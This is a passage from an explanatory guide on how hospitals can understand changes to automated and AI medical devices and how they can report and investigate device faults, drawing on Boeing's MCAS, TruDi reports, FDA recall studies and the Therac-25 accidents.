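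Pilots did not know this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The aviation magazine Flying reported that Boeing also omitted specific training on it. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, in which the stabiliser moves without a command. Pilots correct this fault by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and moving the stabiliser by hand.

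In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares Boeing's assumptions about pilots with what happened on these flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault.

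| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots will readily recognise that the stabiliser is moving on its own | The same false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude |
| Pilots will act at once to remove the extra force on the controls | The Lion Air accident crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements, but not the last few completely |
| Pilots will follow the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory | None of the three crews did so at the first movement |

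Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the other warnings caused by that reading never appeared. The test pilots only had to interpret the effects of the stabiliser's movement, as a wheel in the cockpit turned, the controls grew heavier and the nose went down. The crews in the air also had the other warnings, which can make it harder to tell which procedure to follow. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the American regulator's guidance, so other manufacturers may have made them too.

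According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing answered that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The previous Lion Air flight gives this some support. Its captain noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down, switched off the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. However, he switched the motor off only after several nose-down movements, and he switched it back on once before leaving it off. Pilots recovered on only one of three flights, and did so slowly, which is poor support for a design that depended on an immediate response.

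The pilots of the second aircraft should have had better information, because nine days after the first crash the regulator ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a false reading and instructed pilots to leave the stabiliser motor off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Just before the crash the motor seems to have been back on, and the stabiliser pushed the nose down again.

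The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions, and the flight data cannot show how much the new text influenced them. But even with correct instructions, the crew still had to recover a dangerous aircraft. A warning is only a temporary measure when the machine itself needs changing, and Boeing later changed MCAS.

A hospital buying an automated machine can ask the manufacturer what it assumed users would do when each function failed, and how quickly. It should also ask whether the tests included every alarm that each failure would set off. A nurse may respond promptly to an insulin pump's takeover request in a quiet laboratory, but take much longer when a faulty sensor has also triggered three other alarms.

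### TruDi and the limits of fault reports

After a change to a medical device, the first public sign of trouble may be a rise in fault reports to the regulator. Such a rise is hard to interpret, as the dispute over a sinus surgery system shows.

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, compares the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the change. In about three years without AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since Acclarent added AI, the FDA has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse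 events.

The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

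Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, while 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, so reports became about nine times as frequent. To see why this does not make the system nine times as dangerous, consider what determines the number of reports:

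reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

If surgeons did three times as many operations with TruDi and became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. Reuters did not give the number of operations, and nobody knows what share of problems goes unreported. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several may concern the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame.

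It is also unclear whether the AI did the job that allegedly went wrong. Acclarent said it identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the alleged injuries involved the displayed position of the instruments, which may depend on other parts of the system.

Even so, a rise this large after a major change is a good reason to investigate. A hospital can ask the company how many operations surgeons performed with each software version and how many problems occurred in each. Surgeons can use the reports before the cause is known. If the displayed position might be wrong while the screen looks normal, they should check it against a visible landmark before working near an artery.

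Manufacturers and users may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other incidents to problems with displaying data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. If a display confuses its users, the manufacturer still has something to correct or explain.

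### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because someone has accepted that the device needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3%). They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so there were fewer than 182 separate problems.

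Of the 182 recalls, manufacturers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Still, nearly 97% of the AI devices were not recalled in their first year. A hospital therefore has no reason to expect a new AI device to fail, but it should watch the device most closely in the first year.

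Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty. A 2026 study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also linked missing clinical study information to a higher risk of recall. Neither result proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways. The link is still strong enough to justify a trial on the hospital's own patients before staff rely on an untested device.

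Recall counts also depend on the method. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, another 2025 study, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, and a hospital that watches only for recalls will miss those updates too.

### The same word with different meanings

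Even when engineers tell clinicians about a change, the two professions may understand the words differently. The middle column of this table gives the everyday meaning that a clinician might reasonably assume.

| Word | What a clinician might take it to mean | What it can mean to an engineer or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A test showing that the device works on patients | In AI development, adjusting a model before its final test |
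| Label | A sticker on a syringe | The correct answer attached to an example in the training data |
| Major hazard | One of the worst possible | In Boeing's safety assessment, the second lowest of four classes, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" |
| Recall | The manufacturer takes the device back | Any correction of a faulty device, including a software fix at the hospital |

"Validation" is probably the most misleading of these. The FDA avoids the word for the adjustment stage, though it acknowledges that AI developers sometimes use it that way. Lee and colleagues used it for tests on old records as well as for trials on new patients. A doctor who hears that a model is "validated" should therefore ask on whom and where it was tested, and whether anyone acted on the results.

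Sometimes the professions use different words for the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence in Congenital Heart Disease* gives the example of variables and outcomes, which computer scientists call features and labels. This is less dangerous, because an unfamiliar word prompts people to ask what it means.

Some performance measures also need explaining to clinicians. Developers often summarise a model's performance as its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One clinician could work out what such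 measures meant but could not immediately tell whether a value was good.

The AUC also does not reflect how common the condition is. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not.

| | Ward where 2% have sepsis | Ward where 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, out of 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 80 |
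| Share of flags that are correct | 16 / 114 = 14% | 160 / 240 = 67% |

The model could have the same AUC on both wards even though a nurse should respond to its flags quite differently on each. It is more useful to tell the nurse that about one flag in seven is correct on this ward than to report an AUC.

Research on mixed teams suggests that these misunderstandings are common, but it does not show how often they harm patients. In the Dutch study, AI experts spoke of a "language barrier" and clinicians complained of jargon. Bamgboje-Ayodele, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Health IT Implementation and the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, interviewed 15 clinical, support and IT staff at an Australian virtual hospital, which treats patients remotely. They found that the two sides could use the same English words but interpret them differently.

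Clinicians and engineers may not notice that they misunderstand each other. In *Bridging perspectives*, a 2026 interview study, all the AI experts saw a lack of understanding between the professions, but two of the healthcare professionals saw none. *The Applied Data Analytics in Medicine Program* describes a teaching hospital that gave its projects a neutral leader, who asked what specific terms meant. The teams also spent a lot of time explaining medical terms and processes to data scientists, including how doctors reached a diagnosis or chose a treatment and where a new tool would fit. For a single software update, it may be enough to ask a nurse to explain the change back to the engineer in the nurse's own words.

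### A one-page change notice

The notice below describes an invented update to the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance. It is written for a nurse who knows the old version and has a minute to read it.

| Insulin pump: version 4.2 replaces 4.1 | Intensive care, from 07:00 on 14 March |
|---|---|
| **What changed** | After you press Pause, the pump now restarts by itself after 15 minutes. Before, it stayed off until you pressed Start. |
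| **For which patients** | Everyone on this pump. The danger is greatest if feeding has stopped, for example before an operation. |
| **How failure looks** | The screen reads "Running" when you expect the pump to be off. No alarm sounds. A sedated patient may show no sign of low blood sugar. |
| **What to do** | To keep the pump off, press Stop and check that the screen reads "Stopped". If it has restarted unexpectedly, press Stop, test the blood sugar with a separate meter and call the doctor. |
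| **Checks that no longer work** | The old pre-operation checklist, which says "pause the pump". Use the new one. |
| **Where the old version remains** | Pumps with a blue sticker, until 21 March. |
| **Questions** | Clinical engineer on call, day or night. |

The line on checks is there because of Épinal, where the new wedges made both dose checks unusable. An engineer filling in that line would have had to write "none of the dose checks work", and that might have stopped the change.

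An engineer and a nurse should write the notice about an update together, because the engineer knows what the update does and the nurse knows which habits it makes unsafe. AI experts in the Dutch study said that developers without a clinical background find it hard to judge which limitations are critical.

The hospital should then test the notice on a few nurses who did not help to write it, because a signature would only show that a nurse had received the page. The nurses read the page and then prepare a dummy patient for an operation. If any of them presses Pause and walks away, the notice needs rewriting. If nurses still do this after the rewrite, the manufacturer needs to change the pump.

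If clinicians received too many notices, they would leave some unread. Clinicians in the Dutch study expected colleagues to ignore or forget disclaimers, and some worried about tiring people with pop-ups. A full notice is justified when an update makes an old habit unsafe, changes the meaning of something on the screen or disables a check. Other changes can go in a version history. One clinician thought people would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day, so the best time to demonstrate a change is on the shift when it takes effect.

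### Model Facts labels and the FDA's guidance

The best-known one-page format for medical AI is the Model Facts label, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues designed at Duke and described in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020). The team had a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital, which they intended to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. They designed the label after someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

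That could be dangerous, because a model learns from patients who have already received treatment. In an earlier project, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, they might have denied it to these patients. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, a study of the Duke model, includes an early fact sheet with a warning against using the model's predictions to prioritise patients for intensive care.

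A Model Facts label gives the model's name, location and version, how it calculates risk, how well it performs, how to use it, and when not to. The published example, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Sendak and colleagues wanted hospitals to update the label over time and include results from their own patients. They said the label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption.

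In the Dutch interviews, participants liked the first page of the Model Facts example best of the three formats they saw, but said it lacked information about the training data, including how many patients the data covered and which patients were excluded. They were commenting on a sample document, so the study cannot show whether a label leads to better decisions.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current US guidance on planned changes to AI devices. In the plan, a manufacturer describes its intended changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes later without a new application for each. The manufacturer should not go ahead with an update that fails its planned tests.

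The FDA recommends that the device's labelling, including its instructions, tell users that such a plan exists and that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the device now performs and what data supported the change. Manufacturers should also explain how they will notify users, and provide new training where appropriate. As Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* points out, the guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

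| | Change notice | Model Facts label | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One change to any machine | An AI model as it is now | Planned changes to an AI device |
| Written by | An engineer and a clinician at the hospital | The team introducing the model | The manufacturer |
| What changed | Old and new behaviour side by side | Version number, with a record of changes available | Description of the change and current performance |
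| For which patients | Those affected, and those most at risk | Intended patients, and where not to use the model | Intended patients, and the data behind the change |
| How failure looks | What the user would see or hear | Warnings about misuse | Known problems that the update corrected |
| What to do | Immediate steps | Directions for normal use | Updated instructions, and training where appropriate |

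The three can work together. The hospital can take the facts for a change notice from the manufacturer's information, and new staff can learn from the label what an AI model is for. Only the change notice is designed for people whose old habits have just become unsafe, but it is the least tested of the three, since nobody has tried this version in a hospital.

The FDA's guidance also allows manufacturers to propose updates that install automatically or that differ from one hospital to another. A nurse who works at two hospitals could then find the same model of pump behaving differently in each. Before accepting automatic updates, a hospital should ask the manufacturer for advance notice of each one and a way to delay it until staff on every shift have seen the change.

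## Reporting faults to engineers and investigating them together

Engineers inform clinicians about machines through change notices and labels. Users report faults back to engineers, but seldom have the means to find out why a machine malfunctioned. The best-documented failure of such reporting involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled accelerator that gave six radiotherapy patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

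### The Therac-25 accidents

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They learned little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), managed its software, but a lot about what hospitals reported and what replies they received. Three of the patients died from complications of their overdoses.

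The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient would receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against dangerous settings, but AECL relied mostly on software to do this in the Therac-25.

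| Hospital | What staff saw or asked | What AECL answered |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | A patient felt a burning heat. The physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. | It could not. |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | The machine stopped five times, showing no dose each time. The patient's hip burned and swelled. | A faulty switch was the likely cause, and AECL redesigned it. |
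| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A patient's skin reddened in stripes. | Neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury. |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the patient was in pain. | Its engineers could not reproduce the message. |
| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | The same thing happened to a second patient. The physicist and the operator found out how to reproduce the message. | An engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained how. |
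| Yakima, January 1987 | A second patient developed a striped burn. | After a week of checking the hardware, AECL found a different software fault. |

Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, had nearly worked out what went wrong, but AECL's engineers treated his question as a technical query. The company later told the FDA that it had not heard of the accident until the patient sued, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". FDA investigators' comments suggested that AECL had no system for following up suspected accidents. A hospital that writes to a manufacturer should therefore describe the injury as well as ask the technical question.

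After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the fault either. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It told hospitals that its new design was at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It also wrote to four American hospitals asking them to check the equipment's position by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

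AECL's claim of improved safety hindered the next investigation. Staff at Yakima ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed the heating pad that the patient slept on, to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. The slotted trays used in her treatment might have matched, but the hospital had already thrown them away. The physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had just fitted new safety devices and promised a large improvement in safety. AECL also told them that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

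At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. When she started the beam, the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The only explanation on the sheet attached to the machine was that this was a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the error meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the company had expected these messages to appear only during its own development work.

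The machine had treated the stop as a pause, which the operator could clear with one key. She pressed it, as she had after many harmless stops, and the beam hit the patient again. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator had been told in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already hurt and trying to get up.

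Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day. One reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff also said they knew of no overexposures, although the company had investigated the Hamilton accident the previous summer. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. Hager checked the calibration and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction to her typing, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

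### Why slow testing missed the fault

Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the event with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort, they made "Malfunction 54" appear. The fault depended on how quickly she edited the prescription, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

Leveson and Turner explain the software fault from a description that AECL gave the FDA. In simplified form, it worked like this:

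1. The operator enters "X-ray" and moves to the bottom of the screen. One part of the program selects the beam settings for X-rays and begins adjusting a set of magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, the operator goes back, changes the entry to "electron" and returns to the bottom of the screen.
3. A second part of the program registers the change and moves the turntable to the electron position.
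4. The first part was supposed to check for changes throughout the eight seconds, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. It keeps the X-ray settings.
5. The screen reads "electron", and the operator turns on a beam that does not match the equipment in its path.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. An engineer who typed slowly and carefully would take longer than eight seconds, so the overdose would not occur however often he or she repeated the test. The machine's dose display was no help, because the intense beam overwhelmed the detectors and made them read low. AECL later measured about 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, when a typical treatment was about 200. (The rad is an older unit of radiation dose.)

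The Therac-20 contained the same mistake. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students arrived, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the unusual ways the students edited. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the fault had seemed only a nuisance. Experienced operators triggered it by working quickly and beginners by pressing keys in odd sequences, so both should take part when engineers try to reproduce a fault.

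The Therac-25 was still unsafe after the trigger was found. At Yakima in 1987, a different timing fault let the beam come on while the turntable was in the position for aligning the patient with a light. The patient should have received a total of 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The pattern of his burn led the hospital to recognise, a year after it happened, that the first patient's injury was also an overdose. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents but not yet installed would have prevented this one.

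### What "no problem found" proves

Engineers conclude "no problem found" when they cannot reproduce a fault that a user has reported. Nobody seems to have reliable figures for how often this happens. In 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff, the consultant Jerome Anderson offered a rule of thumb that 70 to 80% of failure reports cannot be reproduced and have causes other than device failure. In the same article, another consultant, Manny Furst, put the share at 5 to 15% in his experience and described these cases as probable user error. Neither gave data, and they may have been counting different things.

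Both men took the verdict to mean that the device was sound, but a short test is weak evidence of that. Suppose a fault appears once in 500 uses. The chance that an engineer will run 100 tests without seeing it is

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer would need about 1,500 tests. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use, which was not true at Tyler.

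In 2018 the clinical engineer Binseng Wang also argued that when engineers can't reproduce an intermittent fault, it doesn't necessarily mean the user made an error. He proposed that they give every repair a cause code, such as "no problem found", accessories, battery or network. They could then look for devices or wards where "no problem found" keeps recurring. A reader objected that codes can hide how a fault happened. In the reader's example, nurses break part of a pump by pulling on the tubing, and the service record lists only a failed component. Engineers therefore need to write down what happened as well as assign a code.

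Over three years, nurses in one American hospital system made about a dozen reports that an infusion pump was running much faster than they had programmed. Each pump's log listed every keystroke and matched the high rate on the display, so the engineers and the manufacturer concluded that the nurses had mistyped. The nurses accepted this. Most of the reports came from the labour ward, and the hospital retrained its staff. Then a nurse there noticed that if she pressed a key slowly and lightly, the pump registered the digit twice, turning 3 into 33. Once she had demonstrated this, an engineer could reproduce it on any pump in the hospital. The manufacturer at first still blamed human error, but eventually recalled the pumps to correct their software.

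The log had recorded what the pump registered, which differed from what the nurses had done. Logs are essential evidence, but they come from the machine under suspicion, so an investigator should test how the machine creates them before using them to overrule a witness.

### Malfunctions and use errors

Engineers may find something to correct even when a device has worked as designed. *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events* (Amoore, 2014) describes a newborn with several syringe pumps. A nurse had set one to give diamorphine, a strong painkiller, at 0.1 ml an hour but had not started it. When it sounded an alarm, the nurse tried to silence it but pressed the wrong key, which added 10 ml an hour to the rate. That key also silenced the alarm, so the nurse had no reason to suspect a mistake. When the nurse later started the pump, it ran at 10.1 ml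 an hour, about 100 times the prescribed rate.

An engineer testing this pump would find no malfunction, because the problem was a use error that the position of the keys and the pump helped to cause. Retraining one nurse would leave the next likely to make the same error. The American Hospital Association recounts a well-known precedent from aviation. During the Second World War, the US Army retrained pilots who kept crashing B-17 bombers on landing, but the crashes continued. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were next to each other and looked identical. Giving them knobs of different shapes immediately and substantially reduced crashes.

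Amoore prefers to keep the term "user error" for incidents that the operator caused or partly caused. He acknowledges that the term sounds like blame, but argues that people do make mistakes and that investigators need a category for them. The category is safe to use if the investigator then asks what made the mistake likely. The table includes three of Amoore's cases alongside the Therac-25.

| What went wrong | Example | Why an ordinary test may find nothing | What to try |
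|---|---|---|---|
| A malfunction that depends on timing | Therac-25 | The engineer types too slowly | Have the user repeat the actions at normal speed |
| A fault in a connection | A pacemaker cable that worked loose | The engineer tests the pacemaker with a firm connection | Test everything that was attached, as it was attached |
| A use error that the design encourages | The newborn's pump | The pump responds correctly to each key | Watch users reach for the controls in the usual place |
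| A use error after a change of equipment | New defibrillators that needed a lower energy setting than the old ones | The defibrillator works as designed | Ask what the user expected, and what staff were told |

Often nobody establishes the cause of an incident. Amoore analysed a database of 1,404 incidents and could identify no cause in over 40% of those involving infusion devices. He attributed most of the rest to the operator. Among patient monitors, by contrast, device failures made up more than half of the causes. He had only short written summaries to work from, so fuller reports might have revealed the causes of some of the unexplained incidents.

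### Why clinicians do not report

Engineers can investigate a fault only if they hear about it, and hospital staff do not always tell even their own colleagues. At Zaragoza, staff who saw a wrong meter reading did not tell the physicists. Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues (2015) reviewed 30 studies in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* and found four main barriers to reporting: fear of punishment, uncertainty about what to report, uncertainty about how the report would be used, and lack of time. In one Australian survey, more than half of the doctors thought the form took too long to fill in or the incident was too trivial to report. More than half of the doctors and nurses said they received no feedback after reporting.

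Only two of the 30 studies were about medical devices, and Polisena and colleagues found none on how hospitals resolve reported incidents. Half of the studies were surveys, which record the reasons people are willing to give. A nurse may find it easier to say that the form is too long than to admit being afraid of a manager.

Alsohime, Temsah and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, surveyed 297 intensive care nurses at a hospital in Riyadh. Two-thirds (198) had encountered a sudden equipment problem in the past year, but only 44 had ever reported one. The researchers inferred from this that about 78% of such events go unreported. This estimate is rough because they counted nurses rather than events, and a nurse who reported one event may not have reported several others.

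The nurses also ranked what they would do if a device suddenly failed. They put examining it according to the manual first, followed by calling a supervisor, switching the device off and on again, calling a biomedical engineer and, last, calling the company. The first two steps are sensible. A restart may get the machine going, but it can also erase the state that an engineer needs to see, and in the dexmedetomidine case it changed the dose units. Switching off was among the first two steps for 117 of the nurses (39%), while only ten (3%) would have called an engineer that early. These were questionnaire answers, so nurses may act differently beside a patient.

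Staff may also stop reporting a defect once they are used to working around it. ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, put underreporting on its list of the top ten technology hazards for 2023. According to a TechNation article adapted from ECRI's report, ECRI asked a clinician about a defect it had found in laboratory tests. The clinician replied that staff saw the problem all the time, "but we figured out a workaround". Such a workaround protects patients only while everyone on duty knows it, and because the defect goes unreported, the device looks reliable in the engineers' service records.

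ECRI's remedies match the barriers fairly closely. It recommends a short form with few compulsory fields and space for a free description. The hospital should forward the completed form to everyone who needs it, so that a nurse has to report a problem only once. ECRI also advises staff to report problems that harmed nobody, and not to assume that a mistake was their own fault.

Some evidence suggests that such measures increase reporting. Polisena and colleagues describe a controlled trial in two Australian hospitals in which training, a choice of ways to report and better feedback together raised reporting rates significantly. Alsohime and colleagues cite Denmark, where a law against punishing people who report took effect in 2004 and reports rose by more than 80% within two years. The Danish figures have no comparison group, and reporting may grow in any new system as people get used to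 it. Neither result shows that patients became safer, which depends on what engineers do with the reports.

### From the bedside to a reproduced fault

The steps below draw on the Therac-25 accidents and on advice from professional equipment investigators. Nobody has tested the whole sequence in a trial.

1. Make the patient safe. This may mean changing to another machine or continuing by hand, and it takes priority over preserving evidence.
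2. Keep the device as it is. Photograph the screen, label the device and move it somewhere secure, with its power on if that is safe. Keep the tubing, cables, syringe and packaging too.
3. Write down the exact actions and timing before the shift ends. Include keys pressed by mistake, alarms silenced and anything the patient felt.
4. Have an engineer reproduce the event with the user present, on a dummy patient or measuring equipment. Start at the user's normal speed, then vary the speed and the order of the actions.
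5. Ask the manufacturer, other hospitals and the regulator whether anyone has seen something similar.
6. Tell the person who reported the fault what the engineers tried, what they found and what will happen next.

For step 2, the clinical engineer Matthew Baretich told C. A. Wolski that a device should stay plugged in to preserve its settings and stored data. Advice on downloading the data differs. DOTmed's *Investigating a medical device-related incident properly can save providers money* recommends retrieving error codes and logs before anyone unplugs the device or uses it again. For devices owned by a patient or another outside party, ECRI's *Ask HRC* (2008) advised against cleaning, testing or downloading anything at first. The two recommendations are compatible if the ward leaves the device alone and a named engineer copies the data later, by an agreed method and with a witness. If the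 device's battery or memory will not last that long, the engineer has to come sooner.

ECRI's *Don't Lose the Evidence* (2014) notes that staff often forget the accessories. Yakima's discarded trays are an example of the possible consequences. Training alone may not fix this. At the Methodist Hospital System in the United States, staff first improved at setting suspect devices aside but soon lapsed, even after refresher training. The hospital then introduced a memory aid, put warning stickers where staff could find them and added the instructions to the employee handbook. ECRI, which gave the hospital an award for the project, reports that correct handling rose from 72% in 2006 to 95% in 2007.

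Step 3 broke the deadlock at Tyler. Baretich complained that devices can arrive in the workshop with only the word "broken". For the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance, a useful report might read: "At 03:10 I pressed Pause, saw I had the wrong pump and pressed Start about a second later. The screen read 'Running', but the syringe had not moved by 03:40. Blood sugar had risen from 8 to 13 mmol/L." An engineer can try that sequence within minutes. A report of "Pump not working overnight" would probably lead to a routine test that finds no problem.

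The engineer should speak to the person who saw the fault, because a message passed through a supervisor can lose the detail that matters. If that person cannot come to the workshop, the engineer can visit the ward at the time of day the fault occurred and look for differences, such as a new brand of tubing or another machine on the same socket. At one hospital system, ventilators shut down without warning, and neither the engineers nor the manufacturer could find a fault. Staff eventually realised that the shutdowns happened only on very cold days. An outside laboratory reproduced them with static electricity stronger than the international test standard required, but within the range a hospital might reasonably expect.

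Finding out whether other sites have seen the same fault is harder than it should be. Therac-25 users learned about each other's accidents mainly through personal contacts. At the time, American law required manufacturers but not hospitals to report injuries, and a government study found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Relias Media's *Device failure requires immediate action* explains that a 1990 law now requires healthcare providers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. A lack of reports from other hospitals is still weak evidence that a device is sound, since they may have blamed their own staff for the same fault. As with TruDi, the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is, but one closely matching report is a good reason to keep investigating.

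Sometimes none of these steps finds the cause, and the hospital still needs the machine. The hospital in Tyler put its accelerator back into use with no explanation for the first patient's injury and no new protection against another. It is better to add a safeguard that works whatever the cause. After the later accidents, AECL added a circuit to the Therac-25 that shut off the beam after a single dangerously strong pulse, independently of the main software. A ward that cannot redesign its pumps can still check the patient's blood sugar with a separate meter every hour until the engineers have an answer. If no such check would catch the harm in time, the machine should stay out of use.

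Withdrawing a faulty machine is not always safer. The hospital with the double-registering keys kept using its 1,200 pumps after warning every nurse, because it judged that hurriedly switching to an unfamiliar model might put patients at greater risk. By then it knew the cause and, unlike Tyler, could tell staff exactly what to check.

### Manufacturers' engineers in hospital reviews

In 2025 the American Hospital Association and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which sets standards for medical equipment, brought together hospital leaders, manufacturers and policy specialists. Participants were keenly interested in letting manufacturers' engineers take part when a hospital responds to a patient safety event. At present, the Association explains, a hospital often discovers a design problem during its own review and reports it to a patient safety organisation,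 but the manufacturer cannot readily see that report. The manufacturer can search the FDA's databases, but the entries may contain too little detail to show how the design contributed. The two associations have promised to work towards joint reviews, but the proposal has not yet been tested.

The Therac-25 history is a good argument for investigating faults together. In March 1987 the machine's users met AECL and the American and Canadian regulators, went through all six accidents and drew up a list of changes in order of priority. Leveson and Turner report that, according to a Canadian official, the group reached a consensus in one day. AECL and the FDA had by then been exchanging letters for most of a year. AECL's repair plan included three of the hardware changes that users had asked for.

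The same meeting showed that cooperation does not help much when only one side can inspect the evidence. The users asked for a printed record of the machine's actions to help them diagnose faults, and for access to the program. AECL replied that the computer lacked the memory to produce the record, and refused access to the program. It also said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them.

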